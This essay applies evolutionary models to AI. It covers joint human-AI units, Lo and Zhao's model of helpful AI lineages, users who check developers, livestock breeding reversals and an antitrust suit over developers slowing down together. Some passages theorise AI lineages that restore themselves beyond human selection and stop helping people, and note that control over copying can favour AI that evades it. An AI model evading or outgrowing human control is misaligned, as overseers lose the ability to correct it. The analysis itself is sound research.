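Changing from one AI model to another is usually much easier than giving up AI. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers said they needed more time to move their work to another model, but by January 2026 the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2. Early farmers, similarly, could change which wheat they sowed but had too many people to feed to go back to foraging. A firm's dependence on AI therefore makes a particular configuration hard to replace only if the firm's records, tools and habits fit no other configuration.

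### Could people and AI reproduce as one unit?

If owners and AI each adapt to the other, it may be misleading to call either one the breeder. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that the two could become a single unit of selection. Something similar happened when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. Their descendants are the complex cells of plants and animals, in which neither partner can still reproduce without the other.

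Rainey uses an experiment on bacteria to illustrate how selection can act on a partnership. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of a red and a green strain. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used samples from each to start two new ones. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived, because selection between wells outweighed the green strain's advantage within them.

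For people and AI to become such a unit, a new partnership would have to inherit whatever made the old one succeed. Inheriting the person's traits and the AI's files separately isn't enough if success depends on how well they fit together. Suppose a furniture shop earns $10,000 a month if it pairs patient staff with a cautious AI sales agent or pushy staff with a pushy one, and $6,000 if it mismatches them. If each new shop picks its staff training and its agent independently and at random, half are mismatched and the average is $8,000, however well the parent shop did. If each new shop copies both from a successful parent, it earns $10,000, and successful combinations can spread.

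In Rainey's example, the law requires every child to receive an AI device loaded with what the parents' devices have learned. Children would therefore inherit this learning along with their parents' genes. Partnerships between people and AI that raised more children would become more common, and people and AI would come to depend more on each other.

This seems unlikely to happen soon. A human generation takes more than 20 years, while GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT. Parents could hand down an AI's stored memories, but a new model might use them quite differently.

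Firms are a more plausible case, because they can open new branches within months. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that closely resemble them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) suggests this could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and staff training became part of an AI system that people could copy to a new site. The new branch would recruit its own staff and train them in the same routines. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most successful branches, and workers would be more likely to keep their jobs the more closely they followed the AI's routines.

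Rainey also warns that whoever starts such a partnership may not end up in charge of it. In complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. People could end up like the mitochondrion even though they created AI. Michael Hochberg, who wrote a 2025 paper on the idea with Rainey, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says that many such transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but led to more complex and stable forms of life. However, neither the stability of the whole nor the fitness of the parts measures the parts' welfare.

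Some would object that the same argument applies to hammers, which have also evolved alongside their users. Rainey replies that AI and its user can adapt to each other much faster, because AI can learn from the user and respond at once. He is right about the speed, but fast adaptation doesn't ensure inheritance. A firm that rents its model may lose it when the developer withdraws it, whereas a carpenter's child can inherit her mother's hammer.

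Even a true joint unit could have a breeder. In the bacterial experiment, the researchers chose which wells reproduced, although neither strain bred the other. The owner of a chain of shops could likewise choose which combinations of staff and agent to copy. She would lose that role only if she could no longer afford to copy any but the most profitable combinations.

### Pleasing a customer and ruling one

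An AI that people enjoy using might not rule them, just as a baker doesn't rule the people who cross town for good bread. Boudry and Friederich suggested the same of spaniels and their breeders. OpenAI switched off GPT-4o even though its users loved it and campaigned for it, which supports this view.

The objection holds as long as people's tastes don't come from the product. If the product shapes the tastes they judge it by, their approval is weaker evidence that they are in charge. But people constantly acquire tastes from what they use, mostly without harm. Someone who takes piano lessons may come to want difficult music she once found dull, and we wouldn't conclude that she had lost control of her choices.

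To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the owner would have approved of the change beforehand if she had known all its effects, and whether she can still refuse the AI without losing too much.

| | She can still afford to refuse | She can no longer afford to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **She would have approved** | An assistant's criticism teaches her to value frank advice | She knowingly gives up her sales staff for a cheaper and better service |
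| **She would not have approved** | An agreeable assistant makes her overconfident, but she could cancel it tomorrow | She has come to prefer flattery, and nobody left at the firm can do the assistant's work |

Only the bottom right case clearly resembles domestication, because the owner has lost both her own standard and the ability to act on it. In the top right case, she agreed to the dependence as part of a bargain, but her successors inherit it without having agreed.

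Altman made a similar distinction in August 2025, in a statement reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*. He thought heavy reliance on ChatGPT was fine if people were reaching their own goals and growing more satisfied with their lives, but bad if the product nudged them away from their long-term well-being without their knowing it, or if they wanted to use it less and felt they couldn't.

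Many people in Kirk and colleagues' trial would probably fail the first test, since few would have agreed in advance to want the AI more while enjoying it less and gaining nothing. But they could easily refuse the AI, at least after four weeks. By contrast, Anthropic would surely have approved of its engineers producing far more code, but it would find it very hard to go back while its rivals use AI too.

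A weakness of the first question is that an earlier self can be wrong. A farmer in 1930 might have rejected hybrid maize out of habit, even with full information, yet been glad of it after adopting it. Asking afterwards what she would have approved of also makes it easy to invent a convenient answer. An owner can reduce the risk of invented answers by writing down what she wants from an AI before she adopts it, then checking the AI against that list each year.

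Whether the manager can afford to refuse is easier to measure, and it can change even if she and the AI don't. If doing without the agent would cost the furniture firm $30,000 a year, she can refuse while the firm's annual profit is $120,000, but not if competition cuts it to $20,000. She could keep the cost of refusing down by having people handle one enquiry in twenty, so that some staff still know how to do the work. But the firm would have to pay their wages every year, and a rival without that expense could charge less.

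## A mathematical model in which careful human selection can die out

Staff who can judge an AI agent's work cost their firm money, and some of the benefit of their judgement goes to other people. Lo and Zhao's model of November 2026 applies the same problem to whole populations. In the model, AI evolves to help people only if enough people take the trouble to favour helpful AI, and the people who do so can become a smaller share of the population. AI's need for people isn't enough to make it helpful in the model, contrary to what Butler thought.

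### Spreading the risk of a shared disaster

The model builds on *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), which describes hypothetical animals that all face the same weather and nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three generations in four are sunny, and then each valley nest produces three offspring while the plateau nests fail in the heat. In the other generations, rain floods the valley and only the plateau nests produce offspring, again three each.

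An animal does best by always nesting in the valley, where its offspring have a 75 percent chance of surviving. But a lineage in which every animal nests there dies out the first time it rains. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, such a lineage grew from 10 animals to nearly 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the next. The most successful lineage put about three nests in four in the valley and the rest on the plateau. Its population fell by only a quarter when it rained, and reached 174 million after 25 generations. There was less rain than usual in the simulation, and with the usual amount this lineage would have had about 7 million animals.

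Spreading the nests works only because every animal has the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, the valley lineage would grow 2.25-fold per generation and the mixed lineage only about 1.9-fold.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to copied AI agents. Suppose that only agents that earn a reward leave copies, and that finishing the task earns the reward in 80 percent of rounds, while following a rule of conduct earns it in the other 20 percent. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80 percent of copies finish the task and 20 percent follow the rule. Each copy then earns a reward only 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it always finished the task, but the lineage survives every round.

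### How AI could evolve to help people

In Lo and Zhao's model, the shared disaster is a failure that hits every copy in an AI lineage at once, such as a fault in the weights they all use or a shortage of electricity. Copies disappear unless someone restores them. The disaster happens with probability p in each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year.

A copy can put everything it earns into making more copies, or it can give up a fraction c to provide a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call a copy that provides the service "aligned", meaning that it helps people in general, whether or not it obeys an owner.

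After a failure, people try to restore the helpful copies but sometimes misjudge. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so at s = 0.5 they do no better than chance. A lineage may also be able to restore some copies by itself.

Suppose failures happen in 5 percent of cycles (p = 0.05), helping reduces a copy's output by a tenth (c = 0.10), people are 95 percent accurate (s = 0.95), and AI can't restore itself. Suppose also that a lineage that never helps anyone grows by half in a normal cycle.

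| Copies that help people | Change in a normal cycle | Change in a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +50% | −95% | 27% |
| 45% | +43% | −55% | 35% |
| All | +35% | −5% | 33% |

Helping slows the lineage's growth in normal cycles but saves many of its copies in a failure. A lineage in which 45 percent of copies help outgrows the other two lineages.

The best amount of insurance is easiest to calculate when people are perfectly accurate and AI can't restore itself. If a share f of the copies helps people, the number that survive a failure is proportional to f, and growth in a normal cycle is proportional to 1 − fc. Increasing f slightly raises long-run growth at a rate of p/f, because more copies survive failures, and lowers it at a rate of (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), because the lineage grows more slowly in normal cycles. Long-run growth is highest when these rates are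 equal, at f = p/c. In the example p/c is 0.5, so half the copies each use a tenth of their output to help people. The whole lineage then uses 5 percent of its output this way, which equals the probability of a failure.

The insurance is worth less if people make mistakes or AI can restore itself. With both included, the formula is:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

The share is 0 if the result is below 0 and 1 if the result is above 1. The quantity r = 2s − 1 is how much more likely people are to restore a helpful copy than an unhelpful one. hH is people's capacity to restore copies, and hA is the lineage's own capacity. The term with 1 − s accounts for unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake, which get the insurance without helping. The term with hA/hH accounts for copies that the lineage restores itself.

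At 95 percent accuracy, r is 0.9, and the formula gives a share of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 if AI can't restore itself. If AI's own capacity is a fifth of people's, the share falls to 0.24. The share is zero once AI's capacity exceeds about 0.42 of people's, so AI stops helping people well before its capacity matches theirs. Even if AI has no capacity of its own, people must be more than about 74 percent accurate to get any help from it.

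More reliable AI would also help people less. If engineers made shared failures one-fifth as common, lowering p to 0.01, the helpful share would fall from 45 percent to 4.5 percent, because the lineage would benefit less from protection against those failures.

These figures assume that people favour helpful AI only after a failure. If they also reward it in normal cycles, every copy can end up helping. In the example, a bonus worth about 11 percent of a copy's output, given to each copy people choose, is enough to produce this result, because the expected bonus then offsets what a copy loses by helping. This matters for any comparison with a real market, where customers pay for useful AI every day.

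A lineage may also help people too little to prevent their decline. In the model, helpful AI speeds up human population growth and unhelpful AI slows it down, so once AI is very abundant, the human population declines unless some minimum share of copies is helpful. If that minimum is a third, people in the example must be 87 percent accurate rather than 74 percent.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values at random, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself and that people gave no rewards in normal cycles. AI helped people at all in 7.9 percent of the draws and helped enough in 2.4 percent. With a normal-cycle reward worth 20 percent of output, it helped enough in 36.4 percent. The increase suggests that rewards in normal cycles matter a great deal, but the percentages aren't forecasts, because the ranges of values were illustrative and nobody has a record of how often such failures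 happen.

### Who pays for careful selection

Lo and Zhao then let people differ in how they select. Careful people find out what an AI has been doing before they restore it, while careless people restore copies at random. Only careful people spend effort and resources on finding out, but careless people also benefit from the more helpful AI that careful selection produces.

Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it without contributing to it. If careless people get the full benefit of careful selection, careful people are always worse off than careless people by whatever they give up to be careful, and their share of the population shrinks every generation. This happens even if 99 percent of people start out careful and the benefit to everyone is far larger than what careful people give up.

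Careful people can last only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Their growth advantage over careless people is:

κ × exposure × helpful share × benefit − cost of care

Here κ (kappa) is the fraction of the benefit that careless people miss out on. Exposure is how strongly AI affects people, and it increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

The share of copies that are helpful depends on how many people are careful, so each careful person gains more when many others are careful too. Suppose careful people are 95 percent accurate, AI can't restore itself, and p and c are as before. Suppose also that careful people would gain a private advantage of 10 percentage points of growth per generation if every copy were helpful, and that being careful reduces their growth by 2 points.

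| Careful people | Average accuracy | Helpful share of AI | Private gain, in points | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 0% | 0 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 77% | 10% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 70% | 81.5% | 22% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| 80% | 86% | 32% | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| 100% | 95% | 45% | 4.5 | +2.5 |

The break-even point, or critical mass, is 68 percent. Carefulness spreads to nearly everyone if more than 68 percent of people are careful, and dies out if fewer are. At 54 percent or below, AI doesn't help anyone, so being careful is a burden with no benefit.

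Greater exposure to AI lowers the critical mass, because careful people then have more to gain. If exposure doubled in the example, 60 percent would be enough. Whether care survives in a population where 65 percent of people are careful therefore depends on how quickly AI spreads. If it spreads quickly, being careful becomes worthwhile while most people still are. If it spreads slowly, the careful share can fall below 54 percent first, and after that no amount of exposure makes care worthwhile.

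Lo and Zhao use a similar calculation for people's ability to manage without AI. The share of people who keep this ability equals the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation, divided by the fraction by which keeping it reduces a person's expected number of children. If the chance is 3 percent and the reduction is 30 percent, only a tenth of people keep the ability. The calculation assumes that people who depend on AI leave no children in a failure. If some did, the share would be even smaller.

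### More AI for the same number of people

AI can also stop helping even if people stay just as careful. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's chance of being restored falls as AI multiplies, and the lineage's own capacity grows relative to theirs.

Suppose AI's capacity to restore itself starts at a tenth of people's, and the other values are the same as in the first example. The helpful share is then 34 percent. It falls to 24 percent when the number of copies doubles, and to about 2.5 percent when the number quadruples. The share reaches zero soon afterwards, although AI is no better at restoring itself than at the start. If AI can keep growing without human help, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, failures can shrink the AI population enough for helpful behaviour to return for a while.

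Dilution has no effect on the helpful share if AI can't restore itself at all, because only people can then restore it. Dilution also doesn't apply to repairs like a software patch, which works as well on a million copies as on ten. Lo and Zhao allow for such repairs in another version of the model. Dilution better describes work that people have to do one copy at a time, such as reading through what each agent did.

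A lineage could also use some of its output to repair itself. In the first example, using 1 percent of output to help people saves 9 more copies in every 100 after a failure. If using the same amount for self-repair saved more than 9, selection would favour lineages that used nothing to help people. The change would be abrupt, because a lineage grows fastest by putting all the output it sets aside for protection into whichever use saves more copies for the same amount.

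### How far the model fits obedient AI

An obedient AI can be helpful or unhelpful in the model's sense. The furniture firm's sales agents do whatever the firm intends. If the firm spends everything they earn on running more of them, they behave like the model's self-directed copies. So do the agents of the owner in the earlier example who dropped human sign-off and grew faster. If the firm tells its agents to spend a tenth of their time giving free advice to schools, they behave like the helpful copies. Obedience means the owner decides how much the agents help, but it doesn't determine what the owner will decide or which owners will grow.

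An obedient agent won't restart itself against its owner's wishes, but the owner may keep backups and restart it because it makes money, whether or not it helps anyone else. For everyone except the owner, the effect is the same as if the agent had restored itself. The insurance argument works only if those who restore AI care about its effect on people in general. OpenAI, for example, brought back GPT-4o after protests because its subscribers wanted it, though it may not have been good for them.

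Brennan and colleagues also say of their own model that selection makes AI behave well only to the extent that its surroundings reward good conduct, and that badly designed surroundings can produce bad conduct just as effectively. For obedient AI, those surroundings include its owner's sales targets.

The main formula may also not apply to obedient copies, because it assumes that each copy acts independently, so that some copies in a lineage can help while others don't. A thousand agents with the same instructions are more likely to do the same thing. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which all the copies in a lineage act together and the best policy is for all of them to help or for none to. With the values in the first example, all of them would help, but the conditions for helping are stricter. People would have to be at least 88 percent accurate instead of 74, and AI would stop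 helping once its own capacity passed 9 percent of people's instead of 42. An owner could avoid these stricter conditions by giving different copies different instructions.

The human side of the model fits business even less well. People in the model inherit their carefulness, so it spreads only through births, whereas a firm can stop testing its AI within days. If being careful lowers growth by 2 percentage points per generation and careless people still get the full benefit, careful people would take about 220 generations, or more than 5,000 years, to fall from 99 percent of the population to 54 percent.

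Treating the model's careful people as careful firms goes beyond what Lo and Zhao prove, but who benefits from the care still matters. If a sales agent makes a ruinous promise, the furniture firm has to honour it, so the firm gets most of the benefit of testing for that fault and has good reason to keep testing. If the agent talks customers into buying desks they don't need, the customers bear most of the cost. A firm that tests for this fault pays for testing that mostly benefits other people, and a competitor that doesn't test can charge less. Careful selection is therefore likely to last longer for faults that hurt the owner than for faults that hurt everyone else.

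### A model of users who check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a situation closer to business. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product and whether to pay to check it, and tend to imitate users who are doing better. Developers choose between making safe AI, which costs more, and unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty.

Checking developers' behavior has the same public-good problem. Once developers behave well, users who trust them do better than users who check, because they avoid the effort of checking. If too many users stop checking, developers can profitably return to unsafe AI.

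How far this goes depends on how much checking costs. In one set of simulations, safe AI was worth 4 units to a user, and developers saved more money by building unsafe AI than they lost in penalties. When checking was cheap, developers settled on safe AI. When it cost 0.5 units, safety repeatedly collapsed and recovered. When it cost 1 unit, developers switched to unsafe AI and users gave up on the product.

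Safe AI was more robust when users and developers learned from their own trial and error instead of imitating others. It survived a checking cost of 1 unit and collapsed only at 2. Enough users kept the habit of checking a developer closely at first and only occasionally after that, which takes little checking but still catches a developer who turns unsafe. This is some reason for optimism about firms, which can experiment, unlike the inherited types in Lo and Zhao's model.

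If the penalty for unsafe developers exceeds the extra cost of making AI safe, safe AI can also remain stable in Bashir and colleagues' model when every user has stopped checking. But the model assumes that someone catches and punishes unsafe developers, and it doesn't specify who pays for this. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) offers one possibility. Its model includes commentators who can investigate developers and so act as a soft form of regulation. One published investigation can inform thousands of users, so they don't each have to pay for their own.

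### What Lo and Zhao leave out

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the values they depend on are hard to estimate. They measure AI's effect on people by population growth, without modelling production or consumption. Population growth is a poor measure of whether people are better off, since people in rich and healthy countries often have few children.

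Much of the analysis assumes that AI adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. In simulations without this assumption, AI took 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to its final behaviour. That is 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years at 25 years a generation. Throughout the first generation, at least 87 percent of AI behaviour was helpful on average, although in one case the share eventually fell to 20 percent. Decades of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of how AI would eventually behave.

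Real AI might adjust much faster. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, when learning is effective enough, AI that passes on what it has learned adapts faster than AI that changes only through selection, and AI that also searches for its own improvements adapts faster still. The furniture firm's agents already pass on their stored records, so an estimate of centuries is probably too long for them.

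The model also covers direct human control over copying. Such control can favour AI that evades it, although an obedient AI wouldn't evade its owner. The control may also have no lasting effect once it ends.

The model's largest gap for owners is that it contains no firms. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that organisations that develop and deploy AI could change what selection favours, and that institutions and collective decisions could change whether careful selection lasts. Nobody in the model can pass a law, set up a testing body or agree with competitors to share its cost. Careful people die out in a model where each person takes on either the whole burden of being careful or none of it.

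## When breeders have changed course

When a farmer wants more milk and the dairy pays for it, nobody can tell which of them is choosing the cows until one of them wants something else. We can therefore test who the breeder is by changing the stated goal and seeing whether the population follows, how fast, and what has to be given up.

Suppose the manager of the furniture firm decides that its sales agents should tell customers when they don't need a new desk. Her firm runs a tenth of all the agent hours in the furniture trade. If all her agents have changed within a week and sales barely fall, she is the breeder in her firm. If the firm then loses half its business to rivals, her agents do only a twentieth of the trade's agent hours. She has still passed the test within her firm, though at a high cost, but she has failed it for the trade as a whole.

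The test is easy to misread because people can announce a new goal without adopting it. If the manager's staff quietly go back to the old agent to meet their sales targets, the selection criterion hasn't changed. Breeders of cattle, dogs and chickens have all been urged to adopt new goals, but not all of them did.

### Cows that took longer to conceive

Between 1964 and 2004, the yearly milk yield of American Holstein cows rose from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg, and by the end of that period the cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) could attribute both changes to selection because the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964. The unselected cows lived under the same conditions as a line that the university bred for milk, and their yield and fertility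 did not change. Slower conception was an unwanted side effect of breeding for milk, which geneticists call a correlated response.

American dairy breeders could not select directly for fertility at first, because nobody published a genetic rating for it. The US Department of Agriculture ranks dairy animals by an index that weights each trait by its worth to a farmer, and the first index, in 1971, counted only milk and fat. In February 2003 the department began publishing a fertility rating for bulls, based on how quickly their daughters became pregnant (USDA 2003). The history of the index's weights in USDA (2026) shows how far breeding goals moved.

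| Year of the index | Weight on milk, fat and protein | Weight on daughters' pregnancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | None |
| 1994 | 74% | None |
| 2003 | 55% | 7% |
| 2010 | 35% | 11% |
| 2025 | 39% | 3% |

*Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that pregnancy rates in dairy cows have risen since about 2000. The rise began slightly before the new rating was introduced, perhaps because the 1994 index had already started to reward cows that stay in the herd longer, and cows that conceive easily stay longer. Better management also helped, including programmes that time each insemination, so breeding explains only part of the rise.

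Breeders could change direction because the modern herd still varied genetically. Ma and colleagues found that forty years of selection had changed about 40 percent of the genome without eliminating any of the gene variants they tracked. In herds where all cows were managed alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter, a difference as large as the breed's entire decline in fertility.

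DNA testing then made selection faster. Fertility has low heritability, so breeders used to need records from many daughters to judge a bull. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, the first official ratings based on DNA came out in January 2009, and within a few years farmers were using mostly bulls that had no rated daughters yet. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports that the average gap between a bull's birth and his offspring's fell from seven years to less than two and a half, and lists fertility among the traits that responded most.

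The new goal was also profitable. When a cow fails to conceive, her owner needs another dose of semen and more labour, and her milking season is badly timed. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) valued the 2003 revision at $5 million a year for the country. Farmers didn't have to give up high yields, and USDA expects selection on the 2025 index to add about 700 kg of milk per cow each decade.

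Profit also limits how far the reversal goes. The weight on pregnancy rate has fallen since 2010, partly because the index now includes other measures of fertility. USDA expects the current weights to lengthen the time to conception by less than a day per decade, compared with more than seven days per decade between 1964 and 2004. Breeders are holding fertility roughly steady instead of trying to restore it to its 1964 level. The index gives animal welfare no monetary value, so a cow's health counts only as far as her owner profits from it.

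The long delay in the United States was avoidable. Norway put fertility into its breeding index in 1972, according to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, using the share of young cows that did not need a second insemination within 56 days. American breeders could have used a record that simple too, but they didn't get a fertility rating until three decades later.

### Bulldogs and Cavaliers in court

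Better measurement would have helped the English bulldog much less, because people already knew about its health problems. They have known since the early twentieth century, as the animal welfare campaigner Åshild Roaldset says in MRCVSonline's *Norway bans breeding of English bulldog*, but they kept breeding and buying bulldogs. Short muzzles and other extreme features make it harder for dogs to behave normally and put them at much higher risk of poor health, according to *To breed or not to breed that is the question* (2025).

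In 2020 the Norwegian Society for Protection of Animals sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders. The society argued that breeding English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels violated the country's Animal Welfare Act, which says breeding should encourage traits that keep animals healthy and able to function well. On 31 January 2022 the Oslo District Court agreed and banned the breeding of both breeds.

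Norway's Court of Appeal kept the ban on breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels but lifted the one on bulldogs, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision on 10 October 2023. Bulldogs may be bred under a specific programme that includes health tests (Supreme Court of Norway, *Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation*, 2023). The ban on Cavaliers applies to purebred dogs (*Norwegian Supreme Court Upholds Ban on Breeding Cavalier King Charles Spaniels*, 2023).

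The bulldog ruling seems to have changed little. The Norwegian Kennel Club says in *English Bulldogs can still be bred* that the required tests are identical to those it already used, so the decision has no practical consequences for organised breeders. A Norwegian professor quoted in Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* thinks the court was wrong to let bulldog breeding continue.

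Bulldogs have flat faces because buyers like them and breeders supply them, so none of this suggests that bulldogs have escaped human control. Campaigners wanted a different dog, but breeders chose the parents and had little reason to change. A breeder earns money from each puppy, while the dog lives with its breathing problems and the buyer may not see the vet's bills until much later.

Breeders could produce a healthier dog by crossing bulldogs with breeds that have longer muzzles, without needing preserved bulldogs from the nineteenth century. But many buyers and clubs wouldn't accept the result as a bulldog. For the Cavalier, a court overrode that preference about three years after the case began. But the judgment concerns breeding in Norway and doesn't make Norwegians want Cavaliers any less, so buyers could look for puppies from other countries.

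### Promises of slower-growing chickens

Chicken companies at least promised to change their breeding goal. The Better Chicken Commitment, which animal charities created in 2017, asked food companies to meet six welfare standards by 2026. According to World Animal Protection's *18 companies drop the Better Chicken Commitment*, the most important standard is a switch to breeds that grow more slowly.

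In February 2026, eight companies with 18 British restaurant brands, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, left the Better Chicken Commitment and formed the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which doesn't require slower-growing breeds. Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments* (2026) reports that charities asked the companies to reinstate their pledges. KFC had already dropped its promise on breeds in 2024, according to eFeedLink (2026). KFC alone buys about 4 percent of Britain's chicken.

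After they left, 110 commitments affecting Britain remained, according to THL UK, the British branch of the charity The Humane League. So companies withdrew about 7 percent of the pledges if THL UK counts each company once, or 14 percent if it counts each brand. The other companies haven't necessarily kept their pledges. The Grocer's *Supermarkets reluctant to sign up to Better Chicken Commitment, NGO warns* reports that the charity Compassion in World Farming was already complaining about slow progress when 107 companies had signed up.

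The companies that left said slower-growing birds cause more greenhouse gas emissions, and an industry source said Britain didn't have enough of these birds. The campaign group Anima International said the decision was "about money and nothing else". These explanations overlap, because a bird that takes longer to grow eats more feed, which adds to both costs and emissions. A barn also produces a quarter fewer flocks a year if each flock takes eight weeks to grow instead of six. The National Restaurant Association, an American trade body, opposes the commitment on similar grounds and expects consumers to pay considerably more.

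Slower-growing breeds already exist, and the few breeding companies multiply whichever birds their customers order, so neither genetics nor the number of breeders explains the failure. But a restaurant that orders slower-growing birds has to compete with restaurants and supermarkets that don't. Having few decision-makers didn't help either, because it let the eight companies leave together, and no single brand had to face the criticism alone.

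Campaigners had more success with eggs. About 83 percent of British egg production is now cage-free, according to THL UK. One reason may be that British egg boxes have to show how the hens lived, so shoppers can pay more for the eggs they prefer, while people buying fried chicken can't tell the breed from the meat.

### What made change possible

| | American dairy cows | Norwegian bulldogs and Cavaliers | British meat chickens |
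|---|---|---|---|
| Did breeders know about the problem? | They had no fertility rating until 2003 | Yes, for about a century | Yes |
| Did the people choosing gain from the change? | Yes, through fewer failed inseminations | Mostly not, since buyers wanted the look | Mostly not, since slower birds cost more |
| Did the law require it? | No | Yes for Cavaliers, but only health tests for bulldogs | No |
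| Was suitable stock available? | Yes, within the modern herd | Yes, in other breeds | Yes, though in short supply |
| Could a few people change the goal? | Yes, by rewriting the national index | Partly, through the breed clubs | Only if large buyers paid for it |
| Result | The decline in fertility stopped | Cavalier breeding became unlawful, and bulldog breeding continued | Eight companies withdrew |

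Private gain explains the different outcomes better than the availability of suitable stock, which all three cases had. Dairy farmers changed course voluntarily once they could see which bulls had fertile daughters. Dog breeders and restaurants knew what was wrong, but changing would have cost them sales or money. A court could force dog breeders to change, while nothing forced the restaurants to keep their promises. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest asking who would pay for a new goal before assuming that better information will be enough.

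### Returning to an older AI

An AI owner can keep an old agent more easily than a breeder can keep an old line of cattle. The University of Minnesota had to feed and milk its unselected cows for decades, while a firm can store a configuration's files for almost nothing. The university's herd was most useful as a comparison, and a firm could use an old agent in the same way. If the furniture firm sent one enquiry in a hundred to the agent it ran two years ago, it could see whether the new agent's customers return more desks or complain more often. This works only if the developer still offers the old model.

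A farmer who went back completely to the cow of 1964 would get 44 percent less milk from each animal, at prices based on the modern yield. So dairy farmers recovered fertility by changing what they bred modern cows for, rather than by bringing back old ones. An AI owner, too, will often do better to choose the next version by a new standard than to return to an old one.

Restoring an AI can be very fast, as the return of GPT-4o showed, but it doesn't bring back lost customers or staff. If the furniture firm's pushy agent has driven a fifth of its customers to a competitor, restoring the gentler agent won't end those customers' contracts with the competitor.

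Owners can also change the goal within days, for example by judging agents on sales minus returns instead of sales alone. But if customers tend to return desks in the third month, the manager must wait three months to find out whether the new standard works, however fast the firm copies its agents. If the firm replaces them every week, it will have gone through about a dozen generations before the first useful figures arrive.

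The livestock cases offer little guidance on this problem because no cattle or chicken breeder ever faced rivals that grew as fast as copied software. Forty years of selecting Holsteins for milk covered only about six generations of bulls, at seven years per generation. American breeders could neglect fertility for decades and still correct course, partly because their competitors' herds also took years to grow. A firm that replaces its agents monthly gets through six generations in half a year, and a competitor could take most of its market before the firm has measured what went wrong. The cases help identify the conditions for changing course, but they don't show whether AI owners could meet those conditions in time.

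### Could developers agree to slow down?

The few leading developers might be able to change the goal together. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The signatories asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

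On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

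Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin.

The plaintiffs don't object when a company slows down on its own or asks the government for regulation. Treating an agreement between competitors differently is reasonable in most markets, where companies that agree to offer customers less are a cartel. But a developer that slows down alone loses the most ground to its competitors. It bears the whole loss while everyone shares the safety, the same public-good problem that careful people face in Lo and Zhao's model.

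Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. Several thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel by applying the "rule of reason", which weighs how an agreement harms and helps competition. Companies could ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for its view of a plan in advance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

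Another expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected that argument. Cooperation on tests or security is therefore probably much safer legally than an agreement to delay model releases, even if both have the same purpose.

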